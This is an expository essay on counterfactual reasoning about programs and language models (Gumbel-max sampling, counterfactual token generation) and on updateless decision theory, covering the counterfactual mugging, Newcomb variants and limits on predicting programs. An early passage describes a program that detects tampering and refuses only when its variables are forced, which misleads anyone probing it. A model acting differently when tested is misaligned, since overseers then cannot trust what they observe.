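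The natural objection is that "Bea is helping" means she is helping by the end in one sentence and from the start in the other. If we edit only line 3, so that Bea turns up regardless of her plans, line 2 has already run and Cam comes after all. Ibeling and Icard accept that giving each variable a time would remove the counterexample. They reply that people seldom put times into their conditionals, and that we often cannot see inside the program we are asking about. An image generator might produce blue sky and clouds when asked for a cityscape, but leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

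I think the objection is right about Alf's neighbours, but it doesn't help someone who has only the sentences and the finished pictures. For D, we should say both which variable we force and when we force it.

Only a few laws still hold. If we force A, then A holds at the end of any run that halts, and so does anything that follows logically from the results. To prove that there are no further laws for programs in general, Ibeling and Icard show, for any consistent list of conditionals, how to write a program that satisfies it. The program has a separate branch for each "if" on the list, so it must detect which of its variables are being held fixed. It does this by trying to change each one and checking whether the change worked.

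This trick can mislead anyone who studies a decision procedure by forcing its variables. D refused when we forced the prize to 0, so we concluded that it pays because of the prize. Another program could first test whether "prize" can be changed, and refuse whenever it can't. It would also refuse under the same intervention, but we would learn only how it reacts to tampering.

### Two programs with the same frequencies

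So far, the input and the rules have fixed the output. A randomised program's output also depends on its seed of stored random numbers. Take two programs that each receive a bit (0 or 1) as input and draw one random bit, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Program 1 ignores the input and returns its random bit. Program 2 returns its random bit on input 0 and the flipped bit on input 1.

| Random bit | Program 1 on input 0 | Program 1 on input 1 | Program 2 on input 0 | Program 2 on input 1 |
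|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both programs return each bit half of the time on each input, so we could not tell which one we had from any number of separate runs with fresh random bits. But suppose that a run on input 0 returned 0. If the input had been 1 instead, program 1 would have returned 0 and program 2 would have returned 1.

Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps. First, we infer the background facts from what we observed, which he calls abduction. Here we infer from the observed 0 that the random bit was 0. Second, we change the input to 1. Third, we run the altered model with those background facts. The code and the seed together are enough to do this, but output frequencies are not, because the last step depends on how the program uses its random bit.

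The programs differ in the same way as the towns of Ashford and Burton, except that here we can read the code.

Our observations may determine only part of the seed. In Icard's example of a race, a tortoise starts at place 1 and moves forward one place at each step. A hare starts at 0 and has a one in four chance at each step of jumping between one and seven places. The program halts when the hare catches up. In one run, the hare jumps one place, rests, then jumps three places and catches up at place 4.

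If the hare had not moved at the first step, the same luck afterwards would have taken it only to place 3, and the race would have continued. The original run had no fourth step, so it contains no information about what the hare's luck would have been there. To draw level at place 5, the hare would have needed to jump at least two places, which has a probability of 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

The hare averages one place per step, the same speed as the tortoise, and eventually catches up with probability 1. If the tortoise were even slightly faster, the race would have some chance of never finishing.

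Ibeling later extended the logic to randomised programs in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018). In general, the probability that B would hold if we forced A differs from the probability of B given that we observed A, as it does with D's prize and the coin. For some restricted classes of programs, the two probabilities are equal.

### The Gumbel-max construction

People often know a system's output probabilities without knowing how it turns random numbers into outputs. To say what it would have done, they have to assume a mechanism. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows how much the answer can depend on that assumption. Its example has four possible results, and taking a different action changes their probabilities.

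| Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actual action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under the other action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A simple way to sample is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into four stretches, one for each result, and pick a point at random. Suppose the result was 2. If the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the other action a point there gives result 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same point gives result 4 under the other action. The order doesn't affect how often each result occurs, so we couldn't learn from any data which counterfactual result is right.

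The first answer is odd because it turns result 2 into result 3, even though the other action makes 3 less likely and leaves the probability of 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. After one result has occurred, a second result could have replaced it only if the change multiplies the second result's probability by a larger factor than the first's.

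The Gumbel-max mechanism meets this condition. It adds a noise value to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. Each noise value is −log(−log r), where r is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each option. With this noise, the mechanism picks each option with exactly its assigned probability. To find out what it would have picked under different probabilities, we keep the same noise values and recalculate the totals.

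Suppose a randomised decision procedure pays with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.4. With a different input the probabilities would have been 0.3 and 0.7. In one run the noise values are 0.20 for "pay" and 0.40 for "refuse".

| | Total for "pay" | Total for "refuse" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual input | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.40 = −0.52 | pay |
| Other input | −1.20 + 0.20 = −1.00 | −0.36 + 0.40 = 0.04 | refuse |

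If nobody stored the noise, we can draw many sets of noise values and keep only those that would have produced the observed result. Half of the sets that make this procedure pay on the actual input also make it pay on the other input, so the chance that it would still have paid is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%. For other procedures with the same output frequencies, the chance can be different. It is 30% if the procedure draws fresh noise for each input, and 0% if the procedure pays on the second input only for noise values that make it refuse on the first.

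Oberst and Sontag tried the method on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They generated records of 1,000 patients treated under a good policy, fitted a model to them that deliberately left out blood glucose and diabetes, and used the model to train a new treatment policy. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, although it did worse in the simulator. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic on average, but it also identified particular patients, including the 10% who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The error came from the fitted model, and keeping the noise fixed did not correct it.

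### What a language model would have written

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Suppose it has answered one prompt and we want to know what it would have answered to another. Running it on the new prompt with fresh random numbers shows what it might write, but not what it would have written with the random numbers from the first run.

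In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) use Gumbel-max to sample each token and store the state of the random number generator at each position. They can then change the prompt, or a token in the middle of the answer, and regenerate the rest with the same noise. Storing only the initial seed isn't enough if generation restarts partway through an answer, because the random numbers used for the first tokens would then be applied to later ones.

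In their main test, they gave 2,000 questions from a collection of real conversations to two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They made two altered versions of each answer, one with a randomly chosen token replaced in the first half and one with a randomly chosen token replaced in the second half. They then regenerated the text after each replacement twice, once with the original noise and once with fresh noise. For both models, the text regenerated with the original noise was closer to the original text than the text regenerated with fresh noise, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

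Even so, small changes can have large effects. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed the heroine of a story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve and kept the noise the same, the next sentence did not change, but the later plot did. Lyra lost everyone she cared about, while Maeve was reunited with a lost love.

They also had Llama invent census records. The men and women in the 114 usable records had the same median income. But when a person's sex was changed and the record was regenerated with the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

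Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, ask what a given sentence would have been if a slightly different model had generated it. Their method changes the model and keeps the prompt the same. It infers a set of noise values that could have produced the finished sentence, rather than storing the noise.

One of their experiments uses MEMIT, a technique for editing single facts in a model, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL. They collected 75 sentences in which the original model placed the Louvre in Paris, then regenerated them from the edited model with the inferred noise. Only 54.6% of the new sentences put the museum in Rome, and the rest still put it in Paris. Other details also changed. For example, a museum founded in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one founded in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The edit also changed about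 10 to 15% of the text in 500 sentences unrelated to the Louvre, which began with the opening words of random Wikipedia sentences.

These results depend on the model picking its tokens by Gumbel-max. This is true for Chatzi and colleagues because they wrote the sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms would give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. They defend their choice by its simplicity and its long use in research on how people choose. Haugh and Singal, as reported by Chatzi and colleagues, argue that counterfactual stability suits some applications and not others, and that it can allow counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

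*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also points out that the method always raises the probability of the token the model actually wrote. This can give strange results when the same token stands for different actions. Suppose a prompt tells a model to write "A" to pay and "B" to refuse, and the model pays with probability 0.6. A second prompt swaps the letters, and the model still pays with probability 0.6, so it writes "A" with probability 0.4. If the model wrote "A" on the first prompt, the Gumbel-max calculation gives a chance of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 67%, that it would also have written "A" on the second. The method therefore implies that a model that paid would probably have refused if the letters had been swapped.

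If the sampler actually attaches its noise to letters, this answer is correct, even though it looks odd. But if we assumed Gumbel-max only for convenience, we could just as well have attached the noise to the actions, and then the model would certainly have paid.

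## Decision theories that depend on outputs for inputs never received

Under most decision theories, an agent compares its available acts in light of what it has observed, so it never needs to know what its own procedure returns on any other input. In the counterfactual mugging, however, agents that reason this way miss out on thousands of dollars on average. Some decision theorists have therefore proposed that an agent should choose a whole policy, which specifies an act for every possible observation, including those the agent never makes.

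### Why choose a whole policy

Suppose an agent who follows causal or evidential decision theory hears the rules of Nesov's game before the coin lands. The agent would want to be the kind that pays on tails, because Omega rewards that kind on heads. Once the coin has landed tails, the same agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both theories "dynamically inconsistent" for this reason.

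Evidential decision theory recommends refusing to pay, even though it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent who has seen tails already knows that it will not get the $10,000, so paying cannot raise the probability that it will.

Nesov's agent learns of the game too late to bind itself by contract, but it doesn't need a contract if it always follows the policy that would have looked best before the coin toss.

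### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed a rule of this kind, later known as updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai considers an AI's decision algorithm that must choose an output, given its source code, S, and a string, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. Dai treats each possible world as a program that may call S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on X, every program that calls S with the input X gets Y back. The algorithm looks for these calls, works out how each world would run with each possible output, and picks the output that leads to the best results.

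A world can also depend on S without calling it. If another subroutine always gives the same results as S, choosing an output for S also determines what that subroutine returns. An accurate predictor's forecasting method is such a subroutine.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the formal details. In the simplest case, the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, and the predictable effects of each policy are clear. The rule is then:

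> Choose the policy f that maximises the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P(w) × U(w, f).

P(w) is the agent's prior probability for the world w, before it makes any observations. U(w, f) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is f. What happens in w can depend on any entry of f, including the entry for an observation that the agent does not make in w.

An agent often cannot work out what would follow from a policy, so the full version includes a "mathematical intuition", a function that gives the probability of each way the worlds might run if the agent had a given policy. Dai left open how to build one.

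Dai's original version, UDT1, chose an output only for the input the agent had received. This can go wrong when copies of a program need to coordinate. Suppose an experimenter gives one copy the input 1 and another copy the input 2, and pays $10 if one returns A and the other returns B. Neither copy has a prediction of what the other will return, so each rates A and B equally. If both break ties alphabetically, they both return A and win nothing.

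In a revised version, UDT1.1, each copy compares all four possible policies before it looks at its input. Two of the four win the money. If the copies check the policies in the same order and pick the first one that wins, they pick the same policy, and each then returns the output that policy gives for its input.

### When policy choice agrees with updating

An updateless agent can still learn from what it observes, as Dai shows with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored on accuracy. Its input is the list of balls drawn so far. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated on each draw would state the same probabilities.

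The two methods agree because the entry for "red" is used only in worlds where the first ball is red. The other worlds add the same amount to the sum whatever that entry is, so we can leave them out when we choose it. Updating also leaves them out, then divides each option's total by the prior probability of drawing red first. Dividing every total by the same number does not change which is largest.

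So policy choice and updating can disagree only if the outcome in some world depends on the policy's output for an observation that the agent does not make in that world. A predictor creates this dependence.

### The value of the counterfactual mugging

Dai writes the counterfactual mugging as a short program. With Nesov's labels for the coin, it has two important lines:

1. If the coin is tails and S("tails") = "pay", subtract $100.
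2. If the coin is heads and Omega forecasts that S("tails") = "pay", add $10,000.

Both lines refer to the policy's entry for "tails", although S runs on "tails" only in the first. The prior weights each world at one half, and updating on tails removes the second line.

| Entry for "tails" | Value with prior weights | Value after updating on tails |
|---|---|---|
| "pay" | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
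| "refuse" | $0 | $0 |

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If Omega's forecast is right with probability q for either policy, paying is worth $5,000q − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − q). Paying is better whenever q is above 0.505, so Omega need only be slightly better than a tossed coin. (*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses in detail how the predictor in Newcomb's problem could achieve significant accuracy.)

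The result is more sensitive to the prior. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a closed box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

Other commenters replied that in Nesov's problem Omega has appeared, whereas nobody has any reason to believe in No-mega. An updateless agent cannot use this reply as easily as an ordinary agent can. No-mega's payment depends on the same entry as Omega's, so the updateless agent has to weigh the two by how likely it thought each was before either appeared. One participant found it obviously wrong to keep using such an old prior. A defender can answer that people have much more reason to expect parties who reward reliability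 than parties who punish it, but this is a claim about the prior and does not follow from the rule.

### Fallenstein's coin

Fallenstein's example, from the post about l-zombies, has much higher stakes and a coin with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega lets the agent choose between creating a Friendly AI (a powerful AI that acts in humanity's interest) and destroying humanity. If it lands tails, the agent makes no choice, and Omega acts on its prediction of what the agent would have chosen on heads. It creates the AI if it predicted destruction, and destroys humanity if it predicted the AI.

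| Entry for "heads" | Coin lands heads (0.001) | Coin lands tails (0.999) | Chance of the good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the AI | AI created | Humanity destroyed | 0.001 |
| Destroy humanity | Humanity destroyed | AI created | 0.999 |

Fallenstein concluded that an agent who hears "heads" should choose to destroy humanity. On 999 tosses out of 1,000, nobody runs the agent's procedure on "heads", so the version that hears "heads" is an l-zombie. Fallenstein claimed that this l-zombie still exists mathematically and "now has the power to influence what happens in the real world". An agent who reasons "I am having this experience, so the coin must have landed heads" will choose the AI, so an accurate predictor will destroy humanity on nearly every toss.

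In 2010, Fallenstein thought the only reason to choose destruction was that an agent would have wanted to rewrite itself beforehand to do so. In a variation that tests this view, Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple on tails. Anyone who knows that Alpha Centauri is not purple knows that the coin landed heads, so no agent ever had a motive to rewrite itself. By 2014, Fallenstein favoured destruction even in this case, because the procedure has to give the same answer in the world where it never runs. Fallenstein added that the agent should be deeply sad about the choice, since anyone who consciously makes it is in the world where humanity is about to die.

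Several commenters denied that an unrun procedure could influence anything. Garrabrant argued that if Omega simulates an l-zombie to find out what it would do, the simulation "brings the L-zombie to life". Another participant pointed out that Omega might rely on other evidence, such as comments the person had left online. A critic replied that Omega would then be running its own model of the program. On either account, the model physically affects Omega's behaviour. If the model is wrong about the procedure's output, humanity's fate depends on the model's output instead.

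The critics are right about what causes what, but the 0.999 figure still holds because it requires only that Omega's model would have been different if the agent's policy had been different. A predictor who reads the program's text meets this condition even if the procedure never runs. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests testing such connections by whether the agent can understand how changes to its input-output map would affect the world, and gain by acting on this. By that test, MacAskill's example of an algorithm that happens to match part of the US economy gives the agent no reason to act differently, since nobody has described a match that the agent could exploit.

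*Doubts about Updatelessness* similarly suggests that muggings that depend on a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds. This affects how much information an agent should ignore. Suppose that before a small counterfactual mugging, the agent may look at an extra bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the main bit 75% of the time. If the main bit is 0, the predictor asks for $1, and if it is 1, the predictor pays $2 to an agent who would have handed over the $1.

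| Extra bit | Value of a policy of paying | Value of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25 | $0 |
| 1 | 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 | $0 |

An agent who always pays averages $0.50, while one who looks at the extra bit and pays only if it is 1 averages $0.625. Updating on the extra bit is therefore better, provided that the predictor holds that bit fixed when working out what the agent would have done. If the predictor also imagines a different extra bit, the agent does better to choose its policy before looking. An agent should therefore update on whatever the predictor holds fixed and choose a policy in advance for everything else.

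None of this shows that a real person who met Fallenstein's Omega should choose destruction. When commenters on Nesov's post changed the request from paying $100 to committing 15 murders, one replied that a person who seems to face such a request is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. Other commenters thought this avoided the question, since Omega is honest by stipulation, and asked what the person should do if sane.

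### Observations an agent can never make

In Fallenstein's example, the agent hears "heads" once in a thousand tosses. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, by contrast, some agents can never make one of the observations. The small box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box after seeing it full. The table assumes a perfect predictor.

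| Entry for "full" | Entry for "empty" | What the agent sees | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box only | Large box only | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Large box only | Both boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Large box only | Empty | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 |

An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the large one full never sees it full. Its output for "full" is still well defined if its procedure halts on that input, because its rules then assign an action to "full", just as D's rules assign "pay" to "tails". That output costs the agent $1,000,000.

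Describing the entry as what the agent would do "if it saw a full box" causes a problem. In the story as told, the large box is full only if the agent takes it alone on seeing it full, but this agent takes both. The supposition is therefore contradictory, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent would take one box and that it would take both. An experimenter could override the predictor and show the agent a full box, but then the predictor would no longer control the box's contents.

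Leong (2018) discusses the same difficulty in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using Parfit's hitchhiker. In this puzzle, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will drive them to town only if they will pay on arrival. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who never pays would not be driven to town, so it makes no sense to ask what they would do there.

One solution is to give the driver a tiny chance of error. Suppose the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000 and gives anyone a lift if it is 1. A traveller who never pays could then end up in town, so the question has an answer. Leong objects that an agent might reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one who makes even very rare mistakes.

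Leong's own solution separates the situation from the input. One procedure turns the traveller's observations, such as "I am in town", into a label for a description of the world, and the traveller's decision procedure takes that label as its input. The label for "in town" picks out a consistent world for a traveller who pays but not for one who never pays, whose decision procedure can still receive the label and return an action. The driver predicts that action. In Leong's words, "it is meaningful to ask what the agent would do given an impossible input", even though it is meaningless to ask what it would do in an impossible situation.

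This is close to the distinction between a program's value and a produced output. It also gives the agent's entry some practical use. An agent that receives an input it thought impossible need not conclude that it is in an impossible world, because its model of the problem may be wrong. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory already uses a very similar technique. Its policies contain entries for observations the agent could not make without contradiction.

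A well-defined entry still does not settle what an agent who sees the million should do. Leong argues in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) that with a perfect predictor, this agent can consistently only take the large box alone, so asking what it should do is trivial. To get a real decision problem, Leong erases the knowledge that the box is full. This leaves two consistent possibilities. The agent either sees a full box and takes it alone, which is worth $1,000,000, or sees an empty box and takes both, which is worth $1,000.

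This calculation is sound, but it evaluates an agent who does not yet know what is in the box. Leong acknowledges this shift from caring about the agent who sees the million to caring about the agent at the end of the problem, whatever that agent sees. Someone who thinks the contents of the box matter to the choice will not accept the shift.

### Policies as nodes in a causal graph

The causal models used so far have a variable for the agent's act but none for its policy. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) add one in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second node that fixes how it responds to its causes. For a decision, this node is the decision rule, which covers every possible observation. Arrows run from the decision rule to the act and to the node that fixes how the predictor makes its forecast.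 The rule's response to an observation that never occurs in any run can therefore affect the forecast, and through it the money.

The graph shows that choosing a policy involves two changes to ordinary causal reasoning. The agent must intervene on its decision rule, not just its act, and stop conditioning on what it has observed. Neither change is enough alone in the counterfactual mugging.

| What the agent sets | What it takes as known | Advantage of paying over refusing |
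|---|---|---|
| Its act | The coin landed tails | −$100 |
| Its decision rule | The coin landed tails | −$100 |
| Its act | Nothing about the coin | −$50 |
| Its decision rule | Nothing about the coin | +$4,950 |

Setting the act has no effect on the forecast, so paying costs $100 on half of the tosses and gains nothing. Setting the decision rule does change the forecast, but this is worthless to an agent who already treats the coin as having landed tails. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it sets the decision rule instead of the act and also evaluates the choice without conditioning on what the agent has observed. They call it "updateful" if it does neither.

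They apply this distinction to three kinds of decision theory, which gives six theories. Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, is one of the updateless ones.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, large box full |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Both boxes |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes |
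| Updateless evidential | One box | One box |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box |

When the boxes are transparent, all three updateless theories recommend taking one box and all three updateful theories recommend taking both, so an agent doesn't need an unusual theory of causation to take one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who would take both boxes average $11,000, while agents who would take one on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box average $990,010.

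The graph also shows why some versions of the transparent problem make no sense. Suppose the predictor forecasts whether the agent will take one box, and fills the large box if so. An agent could follow the rule "take one box if the large box is empty, and both if it is full". If the predictor forecasts one box, it fills the large box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts both, it leaves the large box empty and the agent takes one. Either forecast is wrong, so no accurate predictor could exist. In the graph, the forecast and the act depend on each other, forming a loop. Some philosophers have dealt with this by banning such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the forecast depend on the decision rule, which removes the loop and lets the agent follow any rule.

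For programs, we can measure the effect of a decision rule by experiment. Like Rubin's experimenter, we would assign treatments at random, but each treatment would be a whole program, which would then face the predictor. The outcomes would reflect whatever the predictor learns from the programs' text, including how they would respond to inputs they never receive.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the agent scores each policy on a list by its expected reward in the worst environment the agent considers possible. It chooses the highest-scoring policy, draws an action from it, and passes both the policy and the action to the environment. The environment can therefore respond to actions that the policy allows but the agent never takes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares decision theories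 by the utility an agent would get if someone set it to follow each one. On this measure, causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory, provided that the agents' models are correct and that the theory an agent follows affects its utility only through its act. The counterfactual mugging violates the second condition because, when the coin lands heads, whether the agent gets the $10,000 depends directly on what its theory would have recommended on tails, not on any act of the agent.

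### Paying for branches that did not occur

Many people still think that an agent who has seen tails should keep the $100. As one commenter told Nesov, Omega has already tossed the coin, paying does not make the $10,000 any more likely, and the game will not be repeated. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues similarly about transparent boxes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to judge the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by its payoff.

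The usual reply is that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays on tails should pay when the coin lands tails. This shows that a disposition to pay is worth having. Those who agree with Schwarz can accept that and still say that the disposition leads to an irrational act, just as a reputation for violent revenge might be useful to someone who would be foolish to take revenge.

Another commenter offered an everyday version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him. But other commenters pointed out that you have an ongoing friendship with Bob, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you would not have repaid him for a losing ticket. So people may pay Bob for reasons that do not apply to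 Omega.

The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical game. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would pay either way always ends up with $9,900, and one who would refuse either way always gets nothing, so no branch loses money for the benefit of another. Still, once the coin has landed heads, the prize depends only on what the agent would have done on tails, so a causal reasoner will keep the $100. The game shows that ignoring other branches can leave an agent worse off in every branch, but it doesn't show that an agent should accept a certain loss in Nesov's original game, where the agent who sees tails never gets anything back.

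Some defenders justify paying without giving up updating. If Omega makes its forecast by simulating the agent, then an agent who sees tails cannot rule out being the simulation, in which case paying brings the real agent $10,000. But Leong points out that Omega may be able to predict the choice by high-level reasoning, without a complete simulation. An agent who sees tails would then know that it is real, and this argument for paying would no longer apply.

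Whether an agent can coherently care about what didn't happen is a separate question. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that such preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for coherent preferences under risk, by counting potential outcomes that never occurred as part of the result. An agent who values the $10,000 it would have won on heads therefore need not be incoherent. But an agent who cares only about what actually happens can satisfy the axioms too, so they give neither agent a reason to change its preferences.

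*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating the whole issue as a matter of commitment rather than decision theory. The agent pays because it is "cooperating with your past self", much as a person might keep a promise that has become inconvenient. This makes paying $100 to Omega easier to understand, although Nesov's agent made no promise and had not heard of the game before the toss. The proposal is harder to apply to Fallenstein's coin when Alpha Centauri is the evidence. The agent has known all its life that the star is not purple, so it has no past self who was uncertain about the toss and could have wanted it to choose destruction.

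## Finding a program's output without running it

In the strict version of the counterfactual mugging, nobody runs D on "tails", yet Omega knows that D("tails") = "pay". Omega must have found the value without carrying out D's instructions, which is easy for some programs.

One participant in an online discussion of Newcomb's problem gave a short Python function as an example. It sets a variable to 0, then changes it in two nested loops that multiply, subtract and take remainders 999,000 times in all. The last line is "return 42". A programmer can see at a glance that this line doesn't use the variable and that both loops have a fixed length, so the function returns 42 unless something inside the loops crashes. One instruction divides by a counter, which would crash the program if the counter started at 0, but it starts at 1. These checks amount to a proof that the function returns 42, and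 the programmer doesn't need to calculate any of the intermediate numbers.

Another participant replied that the programmer had run the function. They argued that only the parts that affect the output matter, and here those parts reduce to "return 42", so anyone who predicts the output has run the compressed version. But the compressed version is a different program with the same output. If running any program with the same output counted as running D, a machine that always prints "pay" would be running D on "tails".

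### Bob's JavaScript software

A critic in the l-zombie thread used an invented dialogue to argue against the idea that a program's output can be predicted without running it. Bob tells Alice that his computer has no JavaScript interpreter, the software that runs JavaScript code. Alice points out that she has just opened a JavaScript program and got the right result. Bob explains that his software only looks at the code, works out what the output would be if somebody ran it, and displays that. Alice says that this is what an interpreter does. Bob insists that an interpreter would calculate 2 + 2, whereas his software calculates what 2 + 2 would be.

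The critic thought Bob was talking nonsense, and concluded that static analysis, the study of a program's text without executing it, at some point becomes equivalent to running the program. An analysis that works out the machine's state at every step does all the computation that a run would do.

An opponent replied that the argument depends on the words "at some point", because a predictor may not need to reach that point. Suppose a program has returned 2 for 1, 10 for 5 and 200 for 100. We can predict that it will return 20,000 for 10,000 without seeing its code. Or suppose a program launches nuclear missiles and then returns 0. Someone who reads the code can work out, without launching any missiles, that it returns 0.

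The forecaster may still be running a model of the program, as a critic said of Omega, but the model may have very little in common with the program. For example, a reader soon sees that a program that starts at zero and adds one until the total is negative will never halt, but someone who ran it would never learn this just by waiting.

### When an analysis counts as a run

These cases suggest that an analysis counts as a run of a program on an input if we could read the program's successive states off the steps of the analysis, using a translation simple enough to write down in advance. A similar condition distinguished the foreign calculator, which needs only a change of sign, from the rock, whose labels nobody can write without first working out the program's run.

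| Method | Can we read off the intermediate states? | Is it a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's software adds 2 and 2 step by step | Yes | Yes |
| A person works through D with a pencil | Yes | Yes |
| A programmer sees that the loops cannot affect "return 42" | No | No |
| A forecaster extends the pattern 2, 10, 200 | No | No |
| A clerk looks up the answer in an old table | No | No, though whoever made the table may have run the program |

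The test doesn't always give a clear answer, because an analyst might trace half of a program in full and skip the rest. If the program would compute a person's thoughts, the analyst has perhaps run only some of them. In a Turing test, a judge questions a subject in writing and tries to tell whether it is human. One critic asked whether an l-zombie could pass if someone worked out each reply by analysis alone. Nothing in the test rules this out, but it is hard to see how anyone could predict hours of open conversation without retracing most of the thinking behind it.

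The method also affects whether Omega is honest. If Omega runs D on "tails" after the coin has landed heads, it must give D a false report. If the run is conscious, Omega has lied to somebody. Omega can avoid this by proving a theorem about D's text instead, which doesn't require telling anyone that the coin landed tails.

Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* holds that a person with free will creates new knowledge by making a choice, and that nobody can have this knowledge before somebody creates it. It concludes that the only way to predict the choice is to simulate the person, and the simulated person's decision determines what goes into the boxes. If this is right, no accurate predictor could leave such a person as an l-zombie. But it doesn't follow that every correct forecast must reproduce the person's reasoning. For example, someone who barely knows the rules of chess can forecast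 that a grandmaster will beat them without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make.

### Three theorems about prediction

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose some method H could. We could then write a program G that takes any program's text and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G loops forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. H's answer is therefore wrong when we give G its own text, so H cannot exist.

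In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every question about the values that a program's rules assign, except questions with the same answer for all programs. His extension covers the question "Does it return 'pay' on 'tails'?" For any program M, one can write a procedure that first runs M and then returns "pay". This procedure returns "pay" on "tails" exactly when M halts, so a predictor that could answer the question for every procedure could also solve the halting problem.

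By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) instead check whether the program reads those numbers during a simulation, which is easy to observe.

A time limit removes both obstacles. If D always finishes within B steps, a predictor can run it for B steps and see what it returns. But that means running D, so in Program D's case the predictor must use another method, preferably a faster one.

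The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, limits such shortcuts. It states roughly that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Suppose a forecaster Q is always right about procedures with a limit of B steps, and never takes more than B/10 steps itself. We could write a procedure that runs Q on its own text and input, then returns the opposite of Q's forecast. As long as B leaves room for a few extra instructions, the procedure finishes in time and Q's forecast is wrong. So no forecaster can be right about every such procedure while taking far fewer than B steps.

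| Theorem | What it rules out | What remains possible with a limit of B steps |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | One method that decides whether any program halts | We know that the procedure halts |
| Rice's theorem | One method that decides what any program returns | Running the procedure for B steps gives the answer |
| Time hierarchy | One method that is always right and much faster than B steps | Quick and correct forecasts for many particular procedures |

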